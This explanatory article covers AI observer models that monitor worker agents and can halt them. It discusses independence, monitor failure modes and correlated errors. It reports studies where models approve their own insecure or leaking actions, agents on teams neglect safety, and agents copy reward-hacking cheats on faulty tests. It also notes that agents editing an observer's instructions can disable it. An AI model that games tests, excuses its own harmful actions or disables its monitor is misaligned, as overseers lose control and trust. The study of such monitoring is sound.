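# Independent observer models that monitor other AI agents and can shut them down

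## What an observer with shutdown authority is

An observer model is an AI model that monitors other AI systems at work and does none of that work itself. Some observers can only raise an alarm, while others can shut down the systems they monitor. Companies have grown interested in observers because they now give long tasks to several AI systems at once, and those systems exchange messages and take actions faster than a person can follow. An observer is not a complete safeguard, because it can make the same mistakes as the systems it monitors, and anyone who can edit its settings can disable it. Much of the subject therefore concerns how separate the observer is from those systems and how much that separation helps.

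The monitored systems are agents, a term with no settled definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, does not choose among the existing definitions and includes only products with four properties. A product must work with little human oversight, be able to change things outside the conversation, cope with vague instructions and new tasks, and pursue a broad goal without step-by-step instructions, which in practice means making at least three tool calls on its own. A tool call is a model's request to another program, for instance to run a command, write a file or send an email. Tool calls make agents riskier than chatbots because an agent with write access can do damage directly, while bad advice from a chatbot usually does harm only once somebody acts on it.

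An agent chain is a group of agents, called worker agents, that pass work to one another to complete a task. Suppose a company runs three worker agents on a model from provider A. A planner turns a request, such as "let customers change their delivery address", into a list of jobs. A coder writes the changes, and a deployer puts the finished code on the live servers. The company also runs an observer, a model from provider B that reads the workers' messages to one another and their tool calls, and can halt them. The observer takes no part in the task itself.

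### Authority and switch

Shutdown authority is the power to stop agents, as distinct from the power to warn someone or to refuse a single action. A kill switch is the technical means of stopping them. People often confuse the authority with the switch. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) thinks lawmakers have done so too, and cites the EU AI Act's demand for "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". For Perez, a switch is an artifact, while stopping is an institutional practice that requires deciding what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so and whose knowledge counts.

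Perez's clearest example is an escalator accident. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Any of them had the authority to press the marked stop button beside them, but nobody did until a transit employee arrived. The man died ten days later.

In the company with the planner, coder and deployer, the kill switch might be a command that cancels the workers' credentials. Shutdown authority would be the company's permission for the observer to issue that command without asking anyone. If only the engineer on call may issue it, the observer has no shutdown authority, however well the command works. The observer can also have full authority but an inadequate command, such as one that ends the deployer's current session but leaves its scheduled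 jobs running.

AI agents seem to lack the technical means for a stop more often than the legal or institutional means. Perez had two language models from different laboratories code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in about 80 percent of the 1,213 that remained after screening. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly technical capacity for agentic systems, and mostly legal or institutional for economic and informational harms.

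### The ladder of powers

Between keeping a record and halting everything there are several intermediate powers. Applied to the same company, they run as follows:

1. Log. The observer records what it reads, and nobody learns of a problem until somebody opens the record.
2. Warn a person. An alert goes to an engineer. The workers carry on in the meantime.
3. Refuse one action. The deployer tries to delete a database table and the observer blocks that call, after which the deployer is free to try something else.
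4. Pause a run. The planner, coder and deployer all halt on this task, with their work kept so that a person can inspect it and let them resume.
5. Stop an agent. The deployer loses its sessions and credentials on every task it has.
6. Stop a fleet. Every agent the company runs halts, including those on unrelated work.

An observer has shutdown authority if it can at least pause an agent. Products and proposals tend to cover a range of interventions. A model that reviews each action before it runs, as in the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, can refuse the action. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a commercial kill switch that lets its operator choose whether to stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The research firm Gartner (2025) sorts AI overseers into reviewers, which check output, monitors,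 which track actions for a person or another AI to follow up, and protectors, which adjust or block actions and permissions. The protector category includes both an observer that refuses one file deletion and an observer that strips an agent of all its permissions, though the consequences of a mistake differ greatly between the two.

The ladder ranks powers by how much work they stop, which is only a rough guide to how much harm a wrong decision does. For example, refusing the second half of a two-part database change could leave the shop worse off than pausing the whole run before the change began.

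A miss occurs when the observer lets harmful activity pass, and a false stop occurs when it stops agents that were doing nothing harmful. The base rate is the share of all agent runs that are harmful.

### Three kinds of independence

To say that the observer "runs on provider B" is to make up to three claims at once. Model independence means that the observer runs on a different model from the worker agents, in the hope that it will not repeat their errors. Provider independence means that a different company makes and serves the observer's model, so that an outage or a faulty update at provider A need not reach it. Control independence means that the worker agents, and the people who answer for their output, cannot alter the observer or switch it off. The company could arrange things in any of these ways:

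| Arrangement | Model independence | Provider independence | Control independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observer is a second copy of the workers' model; a separate security team holds its settings | No | No | Yes |
| The observer runs on another of provider A's models; the team that ships the code can switch it off | Yes | No | No |
| The observer runs on provider B's model; its instructions sit in a file that the coder can edit | Yes | Yes | No |
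| The observer runs on provider B's model; a separate security team holds its settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An observer from a different provider is not fully independent if the coding agent it monitors can rewrite its instructions. It provides protection only until the agent changes them, deliberately or by accident. A second copy of the agents' own model that the agents can't access avoids this problem, though it may well share their blind spots.

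The table has no row for provider independence alone because a model from another provider is also a different model, at least in name. (Provider B might have built its model by further training one that provider A had published.) A buyer can easily choose a different vendor and still get the same provider. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied rely on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. A company could therefore buy its workers and its observer from different firms and end up with the same model on both sides.

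### From watchdog timers to guardian agents

Long before language models, engineers built watchdog timers, devices that reset a computer when it stops working properly. According to *Watchdog*, a page on the University of Manchester's COMP15212 course wiki, a healthy system must regularly report that it is still okay, and the hardware forces a reset if a report doesn't arrive in time.

Ganssle, in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, attributes the loss of a space mission to the lack of a watchdog timer. In May 1994 the processor on the Clementine spacecraft apparently locked up with one or more thrusters firing, and the spacecraft burned nearly all its fuel before ground controllers could reset the processor. The designers had foreseen runaway thrusters and set a time limit on firing, but the limit was written in software and failed when the software hung. The processor had a built-in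 hardware watchdog, which the project left unused over the lead software designer's objections. The software team said, however, that a simple watchdog might not have caught this failure. Ganssle concludes that a watchdog must be independent of the processor it guards, and that the guarded software must never be able to reprogram it. Both rules apply almost unchanged to AI observers, and the second is the same requirement as control independence.

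A watchdog timer responds to a missing or mistimed signal, but an agent can delete the wrong database while still sending its signals on time. To catch that mistake, an observer has to read what the agent is doing and judge it. The observer can therefore miss harmful actions or stop acceptable ones through errors of judgment that a timer does not make.

Industrial plants offer a closer parallel on the question of degree. A process plant typically has one system that controls the process and another that brings it to a safe state when something goes wrong. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance on the safety standard IEC 61511, gives five reasons for keeping the two apart. Separation reduces failures that affect both systems at once. It also leaves engineers free to change the control system, makes the safety system easier to validate, protects the safety system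 from changes and intrusions that begin in the control system, and reduces the analysis needed to show all this.

The guidance then describes a range of designs. At one end, the two systems share nothing, not even networks or engineering software, and often come from different suppliers. At the other end, they run in the same controller. The association says that using different suppliers and design teams gives only "some assurance" against shared faults, and that a single controller can be acceptable if it has enough built-in diversity and the organisation takes extra measures. It also warns that in the more integrated designs the same person or team may end up engineering and maintaining both systems, so it asks for separate teams, documents and procedures.

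*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, September 2025) proposes a design for language-model agents in which a dedicated set of agents monitors the others. Its main argument for a separate role is that each worker has only a local view, so collusion between two agents, or an anomaly spread over several, may be visible only to something that reads all the traffic. Sentinel Agents read the messages that pass through a shared space, and may clean up or block a suspicious one or refer it to a person. They report to a Coordinator Agent, which sets the policy and decides whether to isolate an agent or revoke its access. The Sentinels thus mostly hold the lower powers on the ladder and the Coordinator the higher ones, so the component that detects trouble does not order the quarantine.

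The paper describes four placements for a Sentinel. A sidecar runs beside a single agent and checks its inputs and outputs. A proxy is a gateway that all traffic must cross. A continuous listener receives all traffic but does not block any of it. A hybrid combines these placements. The placement limits what the observer can do. If the company's observer is a listener, it can log, warn and halt the workers afterwards, but the deployer's command will already have run. To refuse an action, the observer must sit in the action's path, where its speed matters. In a test that Gosmar and Dahl added in a later revision, a small model on a laptop took more than nine seconds to inspect each message. They judged this fast enough for listening but too slow for blocking interactive traffic.

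The same test gives a first idea of the errors an observer can make. The researchers gave Google's Gemma 4 12B 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks. It flagged 419 of the 500 attacks and 57 of the 500 harmless messages. Those 57 false alarms would have become false stops only if something had halted agents because of them. With the same prompt and thresholds, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B flagged only 11 harmless messages but caught only 217 attacks, largely because it gave lower risk scores overall. Recalibrating the thresholds closed most of the gap. Both models are small, and the test was designed so that half the messages were attacks, a far higher share than a company would hope to see among its own agents.

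The business world was already using the name "guardian agents" for the idea before the Sentinel paper appeared. In October 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2028 forty percent of chief information officers would demand guardian agents to track, oversee or contain the results of AI agents' actions. Gartner's explainer, *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI*, defines them as "AI designed to monitor other AI". The firm expects them to mature in three phases, from quality control through observation to protection. Only the last phase includes shutting down rogue AI, so a product can be called a "guardian agent" and have no power to stop anything.

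Gartner followed with a Market Guide for the category in February 2026. A Hacker News (2026) article contributed by the security vendor Orchid Security quotes the guide as describing deployments as "mainly prototypes or pilots", with some advanced organisations already using early versions. In May, Gartner (2026) recommended that agents that act without approval have "circuit breakers", which halt them when they cross a threshold. A circuit breaker can be a fixed rule, such as a spending limit, with no model involved.

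The Market Guide also calls for "independent guardian agent layers" that work across clouds and platforms. "Independent" here means independent of the platform that hosts the agents, because no single platform can supervise agents that call tools and delegate tasks outside it. A company could meet this requirement and still run the guardian on the same model as the agents it monitors.

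## Why agents should not be left to check themselves

The cheapest way to check an AI agent's work is to ask the agent itself. After the coder in the example company changes the delivery-address page, the company can send it a follow-up message asking whether the code is correct and safe to deploy. This requires no second model, and the provider can reuse the computation already stored for the conversation. But such reviews can fail badly, which is the first argument for a separate observer.

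### A model rating its own work

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models judge an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that they took it themselves. The experiment varied only how the action was presented to the model. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other two formats, the model rated the action either in the same reply that produced it or in its next turn.

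In one test, GPT-5 wrote patches for real software issues from the SWE-bench collection and rated their correctness. The researchers ran each project's own tests to learn which patches worked. They scored the ratings by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated its own patches in a fresh context, 0.92 when it rated a patch from its previous turn and 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same reply. The score fell mostly because ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones.

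The effect also appeared with dangerous actions. The researchers hid instructions in code that led models to write insecure patches, then asked the models whether to approve the results. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch when it was presented as their own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Swings in the other direction, with the higher score going to the model's own action, were five to ten times rarer. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently help.

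A developer could easily miss this in testing. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the two formats that made them look like its own, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. A self-reviewing agent can therefore score very well when it reviews a standard test set of code written by others, and much worse when it reviews the code it writes in deployment.

The bias depended on whether the action appeared in the model's own part of the conversation. In a fresh context, telling the model that it or another model had written the patch typically changed the average score it gave by less than half a point out of ten. The company could therefore avoid most of the bias by copying the action into a new conversation with the same model, which complicates the use of these results to argue for a second provider. Khullar and colleagues call the failures relatively easy to avoid in this way. Their tests were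 short, though, so they don't show how large the effect is after a real agent has worked for hours.

### What a fresh context leaves in place

A model that checks its own work in a fresh context still has the same knowledge and the same gaps. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than the others'. Some models accept almost anything, and some errors are more plausible than others. After the researchers adjusted for both, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the judge had produced it.

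The likely reason is that the judge makes the same mistake twice. When the researchers had models solve the question again without seeing the first answer, the models repeated 79 percent of the known errors in the same or a compatible form. If a coding agent mistakes a destructive database command for a harmless one, a second copy of the same model may well do the same, even with a clean context. The study used small models on a specialised medical visual task, so the figures may not carry over to large models that review code, but the mechanism isn't specific to medicine.

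A related tendency is self-preference, in which a model favours its own writing over that of others. The evidence for it is mixed. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight anonymised answers to each question. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed that same answer, and all eight judges leaned this way. Because the comparison is between rankings of the same answer, better writing by some models does not explain the gap. Results varied more in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), where eight of 20 models favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three showed no measurable bias.

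Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, suspected that earlier studies had confused self-preference with quality and style. They had ten models pick story elements from a fixed list of prewritten sentences, so that no model could recognise its own prose. The self-preference disappeared once they controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and left out two judges that put at least 81 percent of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. However, labelling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 on a seven-point scale. This is hard to reconcile with the weak effect of naming the author in Khullar and colleagues' work, though perhaps labels sway judgments of taste more than judgments about insecure code. Either way, an observer's instructions can leave the label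 out.

Self-preference is probably less of a problem for an observer, because an observer has to tell harmful actions from harmless ones and rarely has to choose the better of two answers. A model's tendency to accept its own mistakes is more serious, and is the first real argument for model independence.

### Checking by the same model, a relative or a stranger

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared how models judge their own solutions, those of other models in the same family and those of models from other families. The study covered 37 models and nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku and school mathematics to specialist science questions.

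To compare the pairings, the researchers defined verifier gain:

*verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all the solver's answers that are correct*

Suppose a solver is right 60 times in 100 and keeps trying until a verifier accepts an answer. If the verifier accepts 90 percent of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, it lets through 54 right and 20 wrong out of every 100. About 73 percent of the accepted answers are then right, a gain of 13 points over the solver alone. If the verifier instead accepts 80 percent of the wrong answers, it lets through 54 right and 32 wrong, and the gain shrinks to about 3 points. The wrong answers it accepts correspond to an observer's misses.

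Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked models from the same family, and largest when they checked models from other families. Better solvers did not gain more from checking themselves. More accurate models accepted more of the wrong answers that they or models from the same family produced, and slightly fewer of those from other families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own.

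Part of the explanation may be that strong models have already checked their work by the time they answer, so a second check by the same model finds little more. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73 percent of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1 to 2 percent for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models.

The study does not translate directly into advice about providers. Its DeepSeek family consists of four Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, so some models counted as unrelated were in fact related, and the benefit of an unrelated model may be larger than it appears. On the other hand, all the problems had known answers, and gains were higher in mathematics and logic, where checking can be easier than solving, than in factual recall. Whether the deployer should delete a certain table probably depends on facts about the company, which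 a different model won't have unless somebody supplies them.

A different model also has to be good enough. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had models pick the best of their own eight attempts at each of 86 competition mathematics problems. Letting a stronger model from another family choose instead raised the score by 3.5 points, while letting a weaker one choose lowered it by 2.3. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found something similar for reviews of code and documents with 150 planted errors. One review by the model that wrote the material, in a fresh session, plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 errors, against 64 for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may only show that GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. A lightweight model from another developer did no better than the original model. Song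 could not check the same-model records against raw output, so the result deserves little weight on its own. Still, both studies suggest that a company that buys a small, cheap observer from provider B could do worse than one that runs a second copy of its workers' model.

A second copy of the workers' model can still be useful as an observer. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes several advantages a verifier can have even when it runs on the same model. It can compare several attempts at the same task, concentrate on one claim, look up evidence that the first attempts missed, and work from checklists built on past failures. An observer that shares the workers' model would have some of these advantages. How much more an unrelated model would catch depends on how often the two models make mistakes on the same cases.

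### Why teammates make poor guards

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that having the company's planner, coder and deployer watch one another would work. In the study, one manager agent divided a programming job among eight coder agents, all on the same Claude model, and the researchers compared the result with what that model built alone. In one task, the program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked it to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep costs under $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

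Teams of agents running Anthropic's Mythos Preview caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the same model did working alone. On a second task, recommending news while avoiding misinformation, the gap was only 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of its members, or even from tests of the team on other work.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others, as riders did when they walked past the stop button on the Somerville escalator. Teams were less likely than a lone agent to run the finished program on real data, to notice missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice it. After the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the lone agent's average advantage across five models fell from 24 points to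 4. This does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers did not assign them at random. The same behaviours also explained far less of the gap on the recommender.

Neither reviewers nor a group chat reliably helped, even when the reviewers were told to think about the safety of the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file, raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average. Adding a written safety specification brought the improvement to 32 points. On the recommender, the safety lead alone made almost no difference, but the lead and the specification together added about 8 points.

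Agents can also pick up cheating from their teammates. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems that contained a faulty test. To pass the test, an agent had to cheat in a way the instructions forbade, for instance by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer. An honest agent could fail the test or report it. In the main experiments, which used an OpenAI model, 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94 percent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 percent of the rest. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

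Neither study tested an observer that watches a whole chain and can halt it. The closest was an ethics lead in a third task of Srinivasan and colleagues, in which agents wrote consulting proposals. The lead stood outside the normal chain of delegation and had authority over the team. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams with an ethics lead scored higher on an ethics rubric than the model did alone. Together with the sepsis results, this supports giving one agent explicit responsibility for the whole system and the power to act on it. It offers little support for running the observer on a different model, since every lead ran on the same model as its teammates.

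Vaid's results count even more strongly against the idea that the observer must run on a different model. In one experiment, a reviewer on the workers' own model read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves, although nearly all of them saw it marked as rejected. The problem arose after the cheat was caught. An observer that can only refuse single actions might have the same problem, because other agents can still read the refused work. Pausing the run or deleting the entry might work better, but Vaid leaves the effect of removing rejected cheats to future research.

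The observer's speed also seems to matter. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82 percent copied it if the record already showed it as accepted. An observer that reads the record at the end of the day would often be too late to prevent the copying.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with model errors

Even if every model made the same mistakes, provider A's conflict of interest might be a good reason for the company to get its observer from provider B. Provider A earns money when the workers run, and its reputation suffers when they misbehave. If it also supplies the observer, it decides how that observer treats borderline cases, and each stop is an admission that its own product went wrong. This can bias the observer even if everyone at provider A acts in good faith. Customers complain about interrupted work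 but can't complain about harm they never noticed, so a team that responds to complaints will gradually make the observer stop the workers less often. Provider B has no stake in making A's agents look safe. The company should still watch for false stops, because B may benefit from making those agents look dangerous, especially if it sells a competing agent.

A faulty update is a more mundane risk. An update that makes the workers more careless could also make an observer on the same model more lenient. The company would see no rise in warnings and might conclude that all was well. An update at provider A would normally leave an observer from provider B unchanged, so a sudden jump in that observer's warnings afterwards would be useful evidence that the update had gone wrong.

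Outages are a weaker reason than they seem for running the observer at a different provider from the workers. If provider A hosts both and fails completely, the workers stop too, so there is less to watch. A second provider helps more in partial failures. The observer's model may be down while the workers' model still runs, or the workers may use up a request limit that they share with the observer. Jobs that the deployer has already scheduled will also run without any model, and an observer at provider B could still cancel them. But a second provider adds its own outages. If the workers must halt whenever the observer is unreachable, and each provider is independently available 99 percent of the time, the workers can run only about 98 percent of the time.

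Finally, an intruder who takes over the company's account at provider A could give the workers new instructions and, if the observer runs under the same account, switch it off. If the observer runs at provider B, the intruder has to break into a second account to switch it off. This only helps if the company keeps the two sets of credentials apart. If both are in a file that the coder can read, anyone who controls the coder can get both.

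## How independent two different models really are

If the company moves its observer from provider A's model to provider B's, the new observer must get right some cases that the old one got wrong in order to catch more of the deployer's mistakes. Changing providers does not guarantee that it will.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose the deployer and the observer each judge the same 1,000 harmful commands. The deployer mistakes a share p1 of them for harmless and tries to run those. The observer mistakes a share p2 for harmless. A shared error occurs when both models mistake the same command for harmless, and that command then does damage.

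If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on a share p1·p2 of the commands. The error correlation, r, measures how far the real figure departs from this. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. To calculate it, take the share of cases on which both models err, subtract p1·p2, and divide by the product of the two standard deviations. A yes-or-no event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), so rearranging gives:

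*shared error = p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))*

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is what correlation adds. If the deployer errs on 10 percent of the harmful commands, it makes 100 mistakes in 1,000, and the observer catches the following number of them:

| Observer's error rate | Error correlation | Shared error | Deployer's mistakes caught, out of 100 |
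|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% | 90 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% | 58 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% | 67 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% | 71 |
| 15% | 0.26 | 4.3% | 57 |

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. At 0.36, an observer that is wrong on 10 percent of all harmful commands is wrong on 42 percent of those that the deployer got wrong. Switching to an observer from another family lowers that to 33 percent. Halving the observer's error rate while staying in the same family lowers it slightly more. If the model from the other family has an error rate of 15 percent, the benefit of switching disappears. This fits Jain and Song's results with weaker checkers from other developers.

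Two models can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong. If their error rates are 10 and 5 percent, both are wrong in 0.5 percent of cases when their errors are independent, and in 5 percent when the less accurate model also makes every mistake the more accurate one makes. Accuracy scores alone are therefore not enough to predict how well one model will catch the other's mistakes.

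### A precedent from the 1980s

Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and the computer acts on the majority result. Engineers expected this method to be very reliable because they assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers ran every version on a million random inputs.

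Each program was right on more than 99 percent of the inputs, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. Using programmers from two universities did not prevent shared faults, since those the researchers first analysed all involved programs from both. Programmers who had never discussed the task made the same mistakes. Four of them compared angles by comparing their cosines, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

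Knight and Leveson said explicitly that their result did not show the extra versions to be worthless. Their later response to critics, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, reports that an average single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on about 40. The published failure rates imply that a group of three would have failed on about one input in a million if the failures had been independent. Correlation removed most of the improvement expected under independence, but groups of three still failed about 17 times less often than single versions.

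*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) gives two reasons why programs written by separate teams fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, so every team is more likely to make mistakes on them. The teams also work from the same specification. In one project, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote a protection program for a nuclear reactor, and every fault the researchers found by comparing the programs came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. The company's agents could easily fail together for the same reason. If the deployer and the observer both work from the rule "do not change important customer data without approval", both may decide that an old address table isn't important. A list of the protected tables would help with this, but buying the observer from provider B would not.

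The reactor project also produced pairs of faults that never made two programs fail on the same input, because one fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0. Something similar may be possible with AI models. Workers trained to finish tasks probably tend to go ahead when they should stop. An observer that tends towards suspicion would share fewer of their errors, but it would also cause more false stops.

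Bishop adds that shutdown systems often use a pair of programs and go to a safe state if they disagree. Such a pair fails dangerously only when both programs are wrong. An observer that can stop a worker on its own judgment is more like this pair than like a majority vote, but much of the research on AI models concerns votes.

N-version programming was mostly limited to safety-critical work because of its cost. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to experiment with it again now that language models write programs cheaply. If the models make the same mistakes, the versions they write will share faults, which was already a problem when people wrote them.

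### How the question arose for language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how independent language models are by comparing the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random.

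Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company. In the most striking case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A customer who used one to monitor the other would have had almost no protection against shared errors on questions like these, despite buying from two suppliers.

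Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to monitoring in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

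Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This worried them because people are likely to rely more on AI oversight as models improve. The formula suggests that the effect on safety could go either way. If the deployer and the observer both improve from 10 percent error to 5 percent while their error correlation rises from 0.36 to 0.6, shared error falls from 4.2 to 3.1 percent, so less harm gets through. But the observer catches only 38 of every 100 mistakes the deployer makes, down from 58.

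### What a change of family buys

Gorbett and colleagues measured both correlation and shared error. They had fifteen models with publicly available parameters, from five families, judge whether claims from five datasets were true. The claims ranged from simple comparisons of numbers to popular misconceptions. To compare families, the researchers used probes instead of the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers, trained here to read a true-or-false verdict from a model's internal activity.

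With one type of probe, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Both models accepted 8.9 percent of the false claims in cross-family pairs and 9.8 percent in same-family pairs. With another type of probe, cross-family pairs again had a lower correlation (0.35, compared with 0.42) but a slightly higher rate of shared error (8.9 percent, compared with 8.4 percent). Shared error in individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent. The difference between cross-family and same-family pairs is tiny compared with that range, so a buyer who knows only that two models come from different families knows very little about how they will perform together.

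This comparison was somewhat unfair to mixed pairs. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those models could appear only in mixed pairs, and both were less accurate than average. When the researchers left them out, the errors of mixed pairs were still less correlated. Shared error was the same for both kinds of pair with one probe and about one point lower for mixed pairs with the other. When the researchers also compared only models of similar size, the remaining differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Using models from different families probably helps a little on average, but these data are too limited to show exactly how much.

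Accuracy made a clearer difference. When the researchers set the probes and the models' direct yes-or-no verdicts to accept equally many claims, the probes shared fewer errors, 9.1 percent against 13.3 percent. The probes' errors were no less correlated, so they shared fewer because they were right more often. Without that adjustment, the direct verdicts shared errors on 30.2 percent of the false claims, because the models answered yes far too often. The company might therefore gain more by making its observer stricter about what it approves than by changing its supplier, though this would again cause more false stops.

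### Nine judges and two votes

Some companies will be tempted to add more observers. If every model were independent and usually right, the majority of a large panel would almost never be wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how far real panels fall short of this, using a formula that survey statisticians apply to samples whose members resemble one another. For k judges with an average error correlation of r:

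*effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)*

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, the correct answer was the one most of 100 human readers had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent judges.

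By the same formula, two models with a correlation of 0.36 count as 1.47 independent votes, and two with a correlation of 0.26 count as 1.59. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, using models from different families instead of the same one therefore adds about a tenth of a vote.

Kohli's results suggest that choosing models from different companies adds little independence. Pairs of judges from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, and pairs from different families averaged 0.39. The three most correlated pairs all crossed families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time.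 The best single judge matched the panel on one dataset and beat it on two others.

Panels of people were more independent, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three datasets. Kohli estimated this by drawing ten human answers per item from the pooled responses, which is rougher than tracking the same ten people across all items. People also determined the correct answers, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. That cannot explain all of the shared errors, because the models were worth only 2.7 effective votes even on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed. If the pattern holds for reviewing agents, an engineer who checks a doubtful case adds more independent judgment than another model would.

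### When mixing models works

Other researchers have had better results from mixed panels. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel used at Amazon to check product data, such as whether a listing's text supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. Seven models from different companies were each given three prompts, making 21 judges. The majority verdict was right for 95.2 percent of products, compared with 92.1 percent for the best single judge. Varying the models improved accuracy more than varying the prompts, as three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8 percent, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9.

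The panel's real lead is probably smaller than three points. For 89 percent of the products, the researchers accepted the original label without human review because the panel's majority agreed with it. An expert checked 400 of these labels and found 12 wrong. When such a label is wrong, the scoring counts the panel as right and any judge that correctly dissented as wrong.

The result does not contradict Kohli's either. Scarinci and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.53 between prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models, and they calculated that their 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Two or three independent votes can still be more accurate than one, but the extra judges cost money.

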